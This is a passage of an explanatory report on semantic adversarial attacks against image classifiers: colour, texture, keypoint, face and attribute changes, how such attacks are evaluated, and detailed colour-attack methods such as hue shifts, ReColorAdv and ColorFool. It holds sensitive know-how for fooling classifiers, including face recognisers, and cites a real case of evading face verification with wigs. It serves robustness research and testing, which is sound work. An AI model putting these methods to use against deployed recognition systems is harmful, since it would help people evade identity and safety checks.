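# Semantic adversarial attacks on image classifiers: changes to colour, texture, keypoints, faces and attributes

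## What semantic adversarial examples are

A semantic adversarial example is an image that someone has changed in a way people can name (its colours, its textures, a face's glasses or age) so that an image classifier labels it wrongly while people give it the same label as before. For example, if someone turns a red car blue in a photograph, people still see a car, but the classifier's answer might change from "car" to "frog". Researchers build such images partly for security, since someone trying to get past a face recogniser has no reason to keep the changes small, and partly to learn what a classifier uses to assign a label.

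### From pixels to a label

A classifier takes a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. Photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each consists of 3,072 numbers. The classifier is a function that maps these numbers to one score per class. A final step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. For example, an image might get 0.90 for automobile, 0.07 for truck, and 0.03 spread over the other eight classes. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

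Training adjusts the function's parameters, often many millions of numbers, until its labels mostly match the ones people gave to a large set of example images. The function may match those labels without using the same evidence as people do.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how wide the gap can be, and gave adversarial examples their name. They took an image x, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f give that label:

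minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. On AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, an average distortion of about 0.0065 per value was enough to cause errors, and the network labelled every altered picture shown an ostrich. Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise of strength 1 made the images hard for people to read, but a classifier still identified 51% of them correctly. A crafted change about one sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

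### What a norm bound limits

The double bars in the formula stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change as a single number. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change to the pixel values whose norm stays under a fixed limit, usually written ε. Three norms are common: the largest change to any value (ℓ∞), the square root of the summed squared changes (ℓ2), and the number of values changed (ℓ0).

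If the red car fills 400 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-sized photograph, and each of those pixels has red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, painting the car blue changes them to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Noise, by comparison, might move every value in the picture up or down by 0.1.

| Norm | Red car made blue | Noise of 0.1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, largest change | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2, root of summed squares | 19.8 | 5.5 |
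| ℓ0, values changed | 800 | 3,072 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows the noise but excludes the blue paint, which changes pixel values by up to 0.7, even though the repainted object is still a car. Raising the limit to 0.7 would allow the paint, but it would also let an attacker erase the car, because any photograph can be turned into a uniform grey rectangle by changing each pixel value by at most 0.5.

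### Replacing the bound with a human judgement

The bound restrains the attacker, but it also supplies the correct label, as Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) point out in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. If an altered image lies very close to a photograph that people have already labelled, the tester can assume that the old label still holds without anyone checking the new image. This made large automatic tests easy to run.

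Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, gave that up. They write F for the classifier and Ω for the human visual system, and state the attacker's problem as follows:

find x* such that Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

A semantic attacker tries to find an image that people give the same label as the original, but the classifier does not. The older problem was to minimise the size of a perturbation δ subject to F(x + δ) ≠ F(x). The new problem has no δ and nothing to minimise, and it allows any transformation that doesn't change the label people give. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) relate the two problems through the set of all images that people would give the original's label. Both kinds of attacker look for an image in that set that the classifier gets wrong, and a norm bound is just one way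 to make sure the image stays in the set.

Hosseini and Poovendran dropped the bound for two practical reasons. Small perturbations leave an artificial trace in the image, which defenders had learned to filter out or train against, and a real adversary may not care about staying close to the original. Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the second reason. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the investigators identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. NIST also cites US federal prosecutors, who said that a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get past the face recognition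 of the identity service ID.me. Wearing a wig is an easily named change that pixel norms do not usefully describe.

A guarantee stated in terms of a norm therefore does not cover such changes. Song and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier for which it had been mathematically proven that, for 94.2% of test images, no perturbation of up to 0.1 could change the label. They generated new images of digits and kept those that the classifier got wrong. Human annotators recognised the intended digit in 88.8% of them. Song and colleagues stress that the proof still holds, because it does not cover such images.

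No program computes Ω, so researchers have to ask people and decide what counts as their answer. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no norm limit, in which an attack would count only if every human judge agreed that the picture unambiguously showed a bird or a bicycle. Song and colleagues accepted a majority of five workers. The same images can score differently under those two rules. The correct label also depends on the task. A car painted blue is still a car, but turning a red traffic light green changes the correct label if the classifier's job is to read traffic lights.

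Hosseini and Poovendran's formula also requires only that the classifier's answer change, not that it become wrong. If the classifier had the original wrong, a recolouring that led it to the right answer would satisfy both conditions. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) start from an image with exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. After the change, most people must still choose that label, and the classifier must choose a different one. They also require that people rate the altered image as barely more "modified" than ordinary images from the same source, within a tolerance of 0.2 on their rating scale. A purple frog is still plainly a frog, so it meets Hosseini and Poovendran's definition, but it would probably fail this stricter one. In this report, people must still give a semantic adversarial example its original label, but the image need not look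 unmodified.

An unrestricted attack has no limit on the size of the pixel change, as long as people still see the same thing. An attack is semantic if people can name what changed. The digits of Song and colleagues are unrestricted but not semantic in this sense, because a model generated them from scratch and there was no original to change. The literature often treats the two terms as synonyms. For instance, *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes unrestricted attacks as those that manipulate attributes such as colour, rotation or style.

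### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the classifier's parameters and gradients. A gradient shows, for each pixel value, how much the probability of a given class would rise or fall if that value changed slightly, so the attacker can work out whether to raise or lower it. In a black-box attack, the parameters and gradients are hidden. NIST also describes a range of grey-box attacks between the two, such as when the attacker knows the network's design but not its parameters. The assumptions behind white-box attacks are rarely realistic, but NIST says the attacks are worth studying because they show how a system performs in the worst case.

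A black-box attacker usually has query access, meaning they can submit images and read the output. If the output includes probabilities, the attack is score-based. The attacker can then estimate the gradient, which they can't access directly, by repeatedly changing the image slightly in a random direction and checking whether the probability of a wrong class went up. If the output is only the final label, the attack is decision-based, and each query gives far less information. The number of queries matters because a real service may charge for them or detect them. *Latent Geometric Chords* reports that one early unrestricted attack used hundreds of thousands of queries, and that a later decision-based attack, which searches among generated faces, used under 20,000.

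Attackers who cannot query a model can still rely on transfer. They make an image that fools a substitute model, to which they have full white-box access, and hope that it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues found early but uneven evidence of transfer. Digit images altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with hidden layers of 100 units, but transfer in the opposite direction caused an error rate of only 6.6%. Random noise stronger than either change caused no errors in either network.

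Transfer attacks still depend on how similar the surrogate model is to the victim, a problem that querying the victim directly avoids. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, attacked eleven ImageNet classifiers with up to 720 queries per image and reduced their average accuracy to 12.1%. The strongest transfer attack in their comparison reduced it to 17.7%. Only the query attack used the victim's output probabilities, so the gap reflects that extra access at least as much as a better method.

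An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce one chosen wrong label. In face recognition, the untargeted version is called dodging (the system fails to recognise the person) and the targeted version is called impersonation (the system recognises the person as a chosen other person).

The attack success rate is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that are misclassified after it. Papers also report the remaining accuracy, or what Akhtar and colleagues call the fooling rate, which is the percentage of adversarial images that the model gets wrong. These measures are not interchangeable. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack flips 720 of those, the attack success rate is 80% (720 of 900) and the remaining accuracy is 18% (180 of 1,000). The error rate over all 1,000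 images, including the 100 that were wrong from the start, is 82%.

### Generative models in outline

Many semantic attacks use a generative model to change an image's content while keeping the photograph plausible. The model contains a generator, a function that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. To edit an existing photograph, the attacker first uses an encoder or a search procedure to find a latent code from which the generator reproduces it, then alters the code and generates the image again. Attackers prefer to search over latent codes because a small change to the code tends to change something larger than a pixel, such as the shape of a smile or the direction of the light. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove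 noise step by step, so it can turn pure noise into an image. To edit a photograph with a diffusion model, the attacker can use a procedure called DDIM inversion to convert it into a noisy code, then alter the image while the model removes the noise again. These methods don't guarantee that the edited image still belongs to its original class, because the generator may reproduce the photograph imperfectly or produce something closer to another class.

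### The five families

Colour attacks shift or replace an image's colours without changing its outlines. Texture attacks change the surface pattern of objects. SIFT-guided attacks alter pixels around keypoints, the distinctive spots that the Scale-Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT) finds in an image. Face attacks add glasses or make-up to a person, or shift their facial features, to mislead a face recogniser. Attribute attacks use a generative model to adjust a named trait, such as hair colour or age.

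The SIFT family differs from the other semantic attacks because its changes have no meaning that a viewer could name, as they could if a car had turned blue. These attacks use keypoints only to select where to change pixels. A classifier's failure on such a test shows that it is sensitive to pixel values in certain places, but not that it depends on colour, texture or any other nameable property.

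The face attacks came first, in 2016, when Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer dodge a face recogniser or impersonate someone else. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts, Brown and colleagues' contest, Song and colleagues' generated digits and the published work on SIFT keypoints all date from 2018. Fazlija and colleagues recount that by 2020 some attackers were recolouring only regions that look natural in many colours, such as a background wall, while others were adjusting the texture of objects or the hair colour in portraits.

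Semantic attacks began using diffusion models in 2023. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) names DiffAttack as the first method to craft adversarial examples with a diffusion model. Its catalogue, which runs to May 2026, lists eighteen papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers. Diffusion is a tool rather than a sixth family of attack. Some of these attacks edit a chosen attribute or transfer make-up onto a face. Others, including DiffAttack, shift the latent code in whatever direction raises the classifier's error, which may change the image in a way nobody can name.

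## Deciding what a test allows and what it counts

An attack success rate depends on how much the attacker can see, which traits may change and how far, whether any wrong label counts, and how many tries each image gets. The tester makes these choices before running the attack, and the right ones depend on what the test is for. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list three common purposes: defending a system against real attackers, finding out how a model performs in the worst case, and measuring how far machines still are from human abilities. They wrote mainly for people testing defences against norm-bounded perturbations, but most of their advice also applies to semantic changes.

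### How much the attacker can see

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the whole system works, because a defender can't count on keeping the design secret. A model that withstands the best possible white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse isn't true. A black-box test makes sense when the tester can't see inside the model, or wants to know what an outsider could achieve with a realistic number of queries.

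Testers who own the model should run both white-box and black-box attacks, since comparing the results can expose a faulty test. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack should succeed at least as often. If it doesn't, the model's gradients may be failing to guide the attack to errors that still exist, a problem known as gradient masking. In a semantic attack, the fault may also lie in the editing model, because the attacker's gradient has to pass through that as well.

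### Which traits may change, and how far

A test needs a range for each trait it changes, such as a hue shift of up to 30 degrees either way on the colour wheel. A wider range exposes more errors but also produces more images that look wrong or no longer belong to their class. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) compares several colour attacks and finds that Hosseini and Poovendran's, which has no limit on its colour shifts, tends to distort the whole picture. ReColorAdv, which allows only small shifts, stays closer to the original.

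A tester can try several ranges and plot the success rate against the width of the range. The curve should never fall, because a wider range includes every edit in a narrower one. If it does fall, the search is missing errors it could have found. Carlini and colleagues add that for norm-bounded attacks the curve must eventually reach 100%, since a large enough change can turn any image into one of another class. A colour attack may level off well below 100%, because shifting the hue of a car image cannot turn it into an image of a frog.

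It also helps to change one trait at a time. If a test shrinks an animal and replaces the background in the same edit, nobody can tell which change caused an error. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes eleven edited versions of each of 4,352 photographs, mostly of animals, with separate edits for background, size, position and direction.

### Any wrong label, or one in particular

An untargeted test suits cases where any error matters, but it can be too easy for the attacker. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, so an attack succeeds if the classifier mistakes a husky for a malamute. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) therefore proposes requiring attacks to evade a broader label. For the husky, this could mean that the classifier no longer labels the image as any kind of dog.

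A targeted test is useful when one particular error causes the harm, such as a filter classifying an obscene picture as harmless. Kotyan (2023) adds in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* that targeted attacks help to show what pattern a classifier associates with a class, while untargeted attacks reveal little about why it failed.

Targeted attacks can also strengthen an untargeted test. Many untargeted attacks lower the score of the right class, but sometimes only raising the score of a wrong class, as targeted attacks do, finds an error. With ten classes, a tester can target each of the nine wrong labels in turn, and should then report using nine attacks per image.

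### The four measurements

Every test needs four measurements:

1. accuracy on the clean images;
2. accuracy after the editing model has merely reconstructed each image, with every trait left as it was;
3. accuracy under random edits within the permitted range;
4. accuracy under optimised edits within the same range.

In this invented example, the classifier labels 930 of 1,000 images correctly. The example assumes that people still give the edited images their original labels, which the tester has to check separately, and that the classifier gets the other 70 images wrong throughout.

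| Measurement (invented figures) | Correct answers lost | Share of the 930 | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0 | 0% | 93.0% |
| Reconstruction only | 20 | 2.2% | 91.0% |
| Random edits | 300 | 32.3% | 63.0% |
| Optimised edits | 700 | 75.3% | 23.0% |

Without the clean accuracy, the attack gets credit for the 70 images the classifier already got wrong, and its apparent success rate rises to 77%. This matters most for weak attacks. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) counts every misclassified image as a success, but it also reports the error rates on unaltered images. One attack in its comparison, which deforms shapes, had an average success rate of 8.3% on nine classifiers that it had not used to make the images. Those classifiers already got 6.7% of the unaltered images wrong, so the attack raised the error rate by only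 1.6 percentage points.

Without the reconstruction, a tester may blame a trait for errors that the editor caused. If reconstruction alone had flipped 250 images in the invented example, most of the 300 errors under random edits would probably have come from the editor. Li and colleagues added noise to photographs and removed it again with a diffusion model. This lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by 2.0 percentage points and that of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions and used here without further training, by 4.9 points. The tester therefore has to measure this loss for each classifier.

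The random edits are needed to tell whether the classifier fails only when someone searches for its weaknesses. In the example, the classifier loses nearly a third of its correct answers to random edits alone. If the edits resemble variation in ordinary photographs, such a classifier will also fail in normal use. Random edits also check the optimiser. If they cause errors on images where the optimised attack failed, the optimised attack needs improving.

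Without the optimised edits, the test may miss failures that are rare among random edits but easy for an attacker to find.

Li and colleagues published all four kinds of figure. ResNet-50 classified 92.7% of their clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell by 2.0 points with reconstruction, 13.3 with random backgrounds and 29.9 with backgrounds optimised against a classifier. The last two figures aren't fully comparable, because the optimised backgrounds started from the original ones, while the random backgrounds did not have to resemble them. All three drops are also net losses, so an image that an edit corrects cancels out one that it breaks. Counting flipped images, as in the table above, avoids this cancellation.

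Carlini and colleagues advise combining the results of several attacks image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose random edits broke 40 of the 230 images that survived the optimised attack. The combined success rate would then be 740 of 930, or 79.6%.

### Why the number of tries matters

If one random edit fools the classifier with probability p, it fails to do so with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, N of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

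1 − (1 − p)^N

A small p grows quickly. The table below compares two invented classifiers that look identical after one try per image.

| Tries per image | Every image has p = 5% | Half have p = 10%, half never fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 32.6% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

The success rate from one try per image can't be extrapolated to a hundred tries, because the chance that a try succeeds differs from image to image. The tester has to run the extra tries and report the success rate for several numbers of tries. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) does something similar for norm-bounded attacks, plotting the remaining accuracy against the number of queries.

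The number of tries can also change the comparison between random and optimised edits. Suppose the 32.3% in the earlier example came from one random edit per image. If every image were equally fragile, four random edits would succeed on 78.9% of them, more than the optimised attack's 75.3%. If the 32.3% came from ten edits per image, each edit would have a 3.8% chance of success, and the optimised attack would look much stronger by comparison. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of calls to the classifier.

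Published success rates are often measured under different limits. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, records whether each paper required success within a fixed number of queries. Two attacks on the same network had reported success rates of 92.2% and 100%, but such figures are comparable only if both attacks worked under the same limits.

For an optimised attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the attack had not finished with the original number. They also recommend starting the search from several random points, and earlier work found that using at least ten was effective.

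The main argument for an optimised search is that random testing can't rule out rare failures, however many tries it uses. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tries have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### What recent benchmarks cover

The largest recent benchmark of unrestricted attacks is SCOOTER, in which Fazlija and colleagues ran three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs, excluding any that already looked edited. Their classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, meaning that its training included attacked images, in this case ones with small norm-bounded changes. An attack that succeeds against it has therefore probably done more than add faint noise.

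Success rates ranged from 8% to 92%, but these figures are a poor estimate of the worst case. Fazlija and colleagues used the settings that each attack's inventors had chosen for ResNet-50, and Carlini and colleagues warn that default settings may work badly against a defended model. The main results also include no success rates for reconstruction or random edits, so they don't show how much of the diffusion attacks' success comes from their search and how much from the diffusion model itself. These gaps matter less for SCOOTER's main purpose, which is to measure how modified the images look to people.

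Alotaibi and Ahmed compare diffusion attacks by success rate, transfer, number of queries, ability to get past defences and, for text, how natural the wording is. Their list has no reconstruction or random-edit baseline either. The 2025 proposal for broader labels comes closer because it would also pair each adversarial image with a non-adversarial one for comparison. Someone judging a recent paper should therefore check for both baselines rather than assume that a benchmark supplied them.

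### Which family to run first

The families differ in how many numbers the attacker can adjust (free parameters) and in how long each image takes. The times in the table come from the 2023 comparison by Chen and colleagues, who used an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. They did not time SIFT-guided, face or attribute attacks, so those entries describe what takes the most time. Diffusion editing has its own row because its time per image is so different.

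| Family | Access usually needed | Free parameters | Kind of image | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Labels only for simple shifts, gradients for some later attacks | Two for a hue and saturation shift, many more for region-by-region recolouring | Any colour photograph | About 4 to 19 seconds per image |
| Texture | Gradients | Up to every pixel value | Photographs with clear surfaces | About 5 seconds per image |
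| SIFT-guided | Output probabilities | Grows with the number of pixels chosen | Images with enough detail to yield keypoints | Many classifier queries |
| Faces | Gradients or many queries | Colours of an accessory's pixels, or positions of facial landmarks | Aligned face photographs | Low for digital edits, high if people must wear the result |
| Attributes | Gradients or queries | One per named trait | Whatever the generator was trained on, often faces | One generator run per try, plus any training |
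| Diffusion editing | Gradients, queries or a substitute model | Often thousands of latent values | Most photographs | About 125 seconds per image |

For most classifiers of colour photographs, a hue and saturation shift is the best first test. It needs no gradients and no generative model. Reconstructing the images without an edit should lose almost no accuracy, so a large loss at that step points to a bug. The shift has only two parameters, so the tester can try a grid of values. Thirty-six hues and eleven saturation levels make 396 edits per image, which cover the range evenly, so an optimiser would add little. The test is unsuitable if colour decides the label, as with traffic lights, or if the images are grey, as with X-rays.

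If the simple shift produces colours that no real object would have, the next step is an attack that recolours selected regions. *ColorFool* (2019) does this without the model's gradients or the compute-heavy training that colourisation attacks require. Texture attacks are worth adding when the tester has access to gradients and suspects that the classifier relies on surface patterns.

Tests of a face recogniser should start with accessories, because a real attacker can wear them. Attribute edits make sense if a good generator for that kind of image already exists. SIFT-guided attacks can come later unless the question is about sensitivity to individual pixels.

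Diffusion editing usually belongs at the end because it is slow. At the speeds that Chen and colleagues measured, 1,000 images would take about 35 hours, compared with about two and a half hours for Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts. Chen and colleagues estimated that faster sampling could in theory cut the time to about six seconds per image, so it is worth timing a current diffusion model on a few images before ruling it out.

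## Changing colour

The simplest colour attack applies one rule to every pixel, such as moving all colours a third of the way round the colour wheel. It takes little computation and requires no information about what the picture shows, but it may produce implausible colours, such as green faces. Later attacks first identify which regions of the picture can plausibly change colour.

### Hue, saturation and value

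A pixel's red, green and blue numbers mix its colour with its brightness. The HSV colour space separates the two, using hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1 through red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta and back to red. Saturation is the strength of the colour, from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid. Value, a rough measure of brightness, is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers.

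The red car from the earlier example has red, green and blue levels of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its hue is 0, its value is 0.8, and its saturation is (0.8 − 0.1)/0.8, or 0.875. Adding two thirds to the hue gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the levels of the blue car. If the saturation also drops by 0.5, the levels become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, a pale greyish blue.

Value doesn't quite match the brightness people see. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, but yellow looks much lighter. A hue shift can therefore change the pattern of light and dark in a picture even though every value stays the same.

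### A random search over two numbers

Hosseini and Poovendran chose to attack colour because people tend to name objects by their shape. If every pixel got its own random hue, the picture would look noisy, so they shift all pixels by the same two amounts, δH and δS:

new hue = (hue + δH) mod 1

new saturation = saturation + δS, cut off at 0 and 1

new value = old value

The "mod 1" means that a hue pushed past the end of the wheel starts again at red.

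The search makes up to 1,000 tries per image and stops as soon as the classifier's label changes. Each try draws a new hue shift from the whole colour wheel and a new saturation shift between −i/1,000 and i/1,000, where i is the number of the try, counting from zero. The first try therefore changes only the hue, while try 500 can move the saturation by up to 0.5 either way. Hosseini and Poovendran start with small saturation shifts because large ones make a picture grey or garish.

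They tested three networks on CIFAR-10. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Network | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% | 93.9% |
| Madry model, trained to resist small pixel changes | 87.3% | 8.4% | 90.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images as well | 89.9% | 69.1% | 23.1% |

(The introduction to their paper gives 8.6% for the Madry model, but the results section and table give 8.4%.) The Madry model's training protects against tiny changes to pixel values, and recolouring changes them far more. The third network was given randomly shifted copies of its training images in every round of training. This lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 3.7 percentage points but kept most of its answers correct under attack. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that such a network may still fail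 on other kinds of semantic change.

### What the thousand tries reveal

The first try, a single random hue shift, fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of images. About 6% of the images that VGG16 had classified correctly (5.7 out of 93.6) survived all 1,000 tries. If every try on every image had an independent 14% chance of success, about 5% of the images (0.86^20) would survive 20 tries, and the expected share surviving 1,000 tries would be less than one in 10^65.

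The images must therefore differ greatly in vulnerability. For an image to have a 50% chance of surviving 1,000 independent tries, each try must succeed less than 0.07% of the time, about one two-hundredth of the average for the first try. Later tries also change the saturation, which makes the survivors' resistance more striking because the attack has more freedom. A thousand tries cover the range of possible shifts fairly densely, since the shifts vary in only two numbers, so most survivors probably have few or no colour shifts that fool the network.

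*ColorFool* checks the same thing more directly by running a different random recolouring attack 500 times on each of thirteen ImageNet photographs. On the photographs where the attack always succeeded, it usually needed few tries. Most runs on a given photograph also ended in the same wrong label.

### One smooth rule for all colours

A hue shift moves every hue by the same amount. ReColorAdv, the attack introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), can change different colours in different ways. It searches for a function f that maps any colour to a new one and applies it to every pixel, so pixels of the same colour get the same new colour wherever they are in the picture. This tends to preserve outlines and shading, so the change can be larger than pixel-by-pixel noise before people notice it.

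The attack stores f as a grid of points in colour space, each with its own new colour. For a colour between grid points, it takes a weighted average of the eight surrounding points. Two constraints keep the result plausible. No grid colour may move by more than a fixed amount in any channel, and neighbouring grid colours should move in similar ways. The attack enforces the first constraint strictly and the second through a penalty:

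minimise L_adv(f, x) + 0.05 · L_smooth(f)

L_adv measures how far the correct class's score is above the highest wrong score, and is zero once a wrong class leads. L_smooth adds up the differences between the movements of neighbouring grid points. The attack needs white-box access because it follows the classifier's gradients. It runs for 300 steps and keeps the best result.

Laidlaw and Feizi tried the attack in ordinary RGB and in CIELUV, a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. The RGB version sometimes left bright green patches. The CIELUV version looked more natural and also fooled the classifier more often. Its grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three numbers each. That makes 49,152 numbers, sixteen times as many as in a CIFAR-10 picture, so the constraints matter a great deal. When the grid was too fine along the lightness axis,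 the attack could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

ReColorAdv reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0%, or to 5.9% when it changed colours in RGB. Its changes are much smaller than those of a hue shift. In RGB, each channel can move by at most 0.1, so the red car's 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 could become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, but the car could not turn blue. The RGB version is also a norm-bounded attack, with a limit about three times the usual 8/255.

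This helps explain why ordinary defences did better here than against hue shifts. A ResNet-32 trained against pixel changes of up to 8/255 had an accuracy of 84.8% on clean images, 74.9% under the RGB attack and 50.6% under the CIELUV attack. A network trained on ReColorAdv images did slightly worse under the CIELUV attack, at 45.8%. When Laidlaw and Feizi combined ReColorAdv with small pixel changes and slight spatial warping, the accuracy of the most robust network they tested fell to 5.7%.

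### Colour filters

*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes an attack called Adversarial Colour Enhancement (ACE). Like the "curves" tool in many photo editors, ACE maps old brightness to new brightness in each colour channel. It divides each channel's range into K pieces, uses a straight line for the mapping in each piece, and adjusts the lines until the classifier misclassifies the image. With 64 pieces per channel, it adjusts only 192 numbers.

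A filter differs from ReColorAdv mainly in that it changes each channel independently. To turn the red car blue, the red curve must map 0.8 to 0.1 and the blue curve must map 0.1 to 0.8. A light grey road with a value of 0.8 in every channel would also lose most of its red, so it couldn't stay grey. ReColorAdv can change the car and the road separately because their full colours differ, although its limits rule out such a large change.

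### The objection to global shifts

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) argues that people can easily spot images made by shifting hue and saturation across the whole image, and that the method fails when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In the paper's ImageNet test, the method produced the target label only 1.2% of the time. Hosseini and Poovendran had reported 35.4% on CIFAR-10.

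Much of this gap may come from the number of classes. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong labels, so a success rate of 35.4% means that colour shifts could produce about three of them. Each ImageNet image has 999, so an attack that could produce twelve of them for every image would still produce a randomly chosen one only 1.2% of the time. The low figure shows that two numbers are too few to steer a classifier towards a chosen label, but it doesn't show that colour matters less on ImageNet.

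The complaint that the images look unnatural is harder to dismiss, since shifting the colours of a whole image also changes skin and sky. This matters most for an attacker who has to get past a human reviewer. Restricting the change to certain regions hasn't fully solved the problem either. People noticed the changes made by all three colour attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested.

### Steering a colourisation network

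Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack, cAdv, uses a neural network that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. The network takes three inputs: the lightness of every pixel (L), a few colour hints (H), and a mask (M) that marks where the hints apply. A user might mark one spot on an umbrella as red, and the network would colour the rest to match. The network was trained on real photographs, so its colours tend to look natural and stop at the edges of objects.

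The attacker removes the colour from a photograph and looks for hints that make the recoloured version fool the classifier:

minimise J(F(C(L, H, M)), t) over H and M

Here C is the colourisation network, F is the classifier, and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. J is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the classifier gives t a higher probability. The attack sends gradients back through both networks to adjust the hints and the mask together. It stops when the classifier predicts t and its confidence has settled. Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the parameters of the colourisation network itself, which made the search easier but produced unrealistic colours.

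To find which regions can take almost any colour, the attack first blurs the photograph's colours slightly and sorts its pixels into eight clusters of similar colour. The colourisation network then gives a probability for each possible colour at each pixel. The entropy of these probabilities measures how ambiguous the pixel's colour is. If the network gives 90% to grey and 10% to blue, as it might for a road, the entropy is about 0.5 bits. If it gives eight colours equal probability, as it might for an umbrella, the entropy is 3 bits. The clusters with the lowest average entropy have the least ambiguous colours.

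The search starts with 50 hints, which the attack copies from points in the original photograph's lowest-entropy clusters. They guide the network to keep the road grey while the umbrella changes. Bhattad and colleagues got the best balance by drawing hints from four of the eight clusters. Using more clusters kept the picture closer to the original but left less room for adversarial colours. With 500 hints, it was hard to match them all and still fool the classifier, and the colours often looked unrealistic.

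With white-box access, cAdv produced the chosen label 99.8% of the time on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and 100% of the time on VGG19. The test images came from ten clearly different ImageNet classes, and the classifier had labelled all of them correctly before the attack. In a user study, people could barely tell the altered images from real photographs.

Images made to fool one of the three networks were much less effective against the other two, fooling them between 18% and 31% of the time. Images made for ResNet-50 fooled the others 29% and 31% of the time, compared with 5% to 17% for two attacks that add small pixel changes and one that warps the image.

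Bhattad and colleagues suggest that cAdv works so well because it creates patches that differ from their surroundings only in colour, and the ImageNet images used to train the classifiers probably contain few such patches. In ordinary photographs, a change of colour usually comes with a change of brightness, but cAdv leaves the lightness alone.

### Protecting skin, sky, plants and water

*ColorFool* uses a segmentation network to assign each pixel to one of 150 types of region, such as wall, person or grass. It singles out four groups whose colours viewers are likely to notice: people, vegetation, sky and water.

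The attack works in the Lab colour space, where L is lightness, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow. It never changes L. People keep their original colours. Vegetation can shift only between green and yellow, and sky and water only between green and blue. Everything else can take any colour. The attack tries random shifts within these ranges, starting with small ones and making them larger after each failure, until the classifier's label changes.

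On ImageNet, ColorFool changed ResNet-50's label for 91.7% of images. A version without the protected ranges reached 94.8%, so protecting the four groups lowered the rate by only about three points. The global hue and saturation shift changed the label for 88.9% in the same test. These figures count any change of label, even for images that ResNet-50 already misclassified, so they aren't attack success rates in the strict sense. ResNet-50 classified only 72.6% of the clean images correctly.

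The protected ranges explain only a small part of why ColorFool transfers less well than the global shift. Images made for ResNet-50 changed ResNet-18's label 34.8% of the time with ColorFool and 54.0% with the global shift. *ColorFool* attributes this difference to the global shift's large changes across the whole image, including the regions most informative to a classifier. However, dropping the protected ranges raised ColorFool's transfer rate only to 36.2%. The rest of the gap may have some other cause, such as how far each attack moves the colours before it succeeds.

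### Borrowing the colours of real objects

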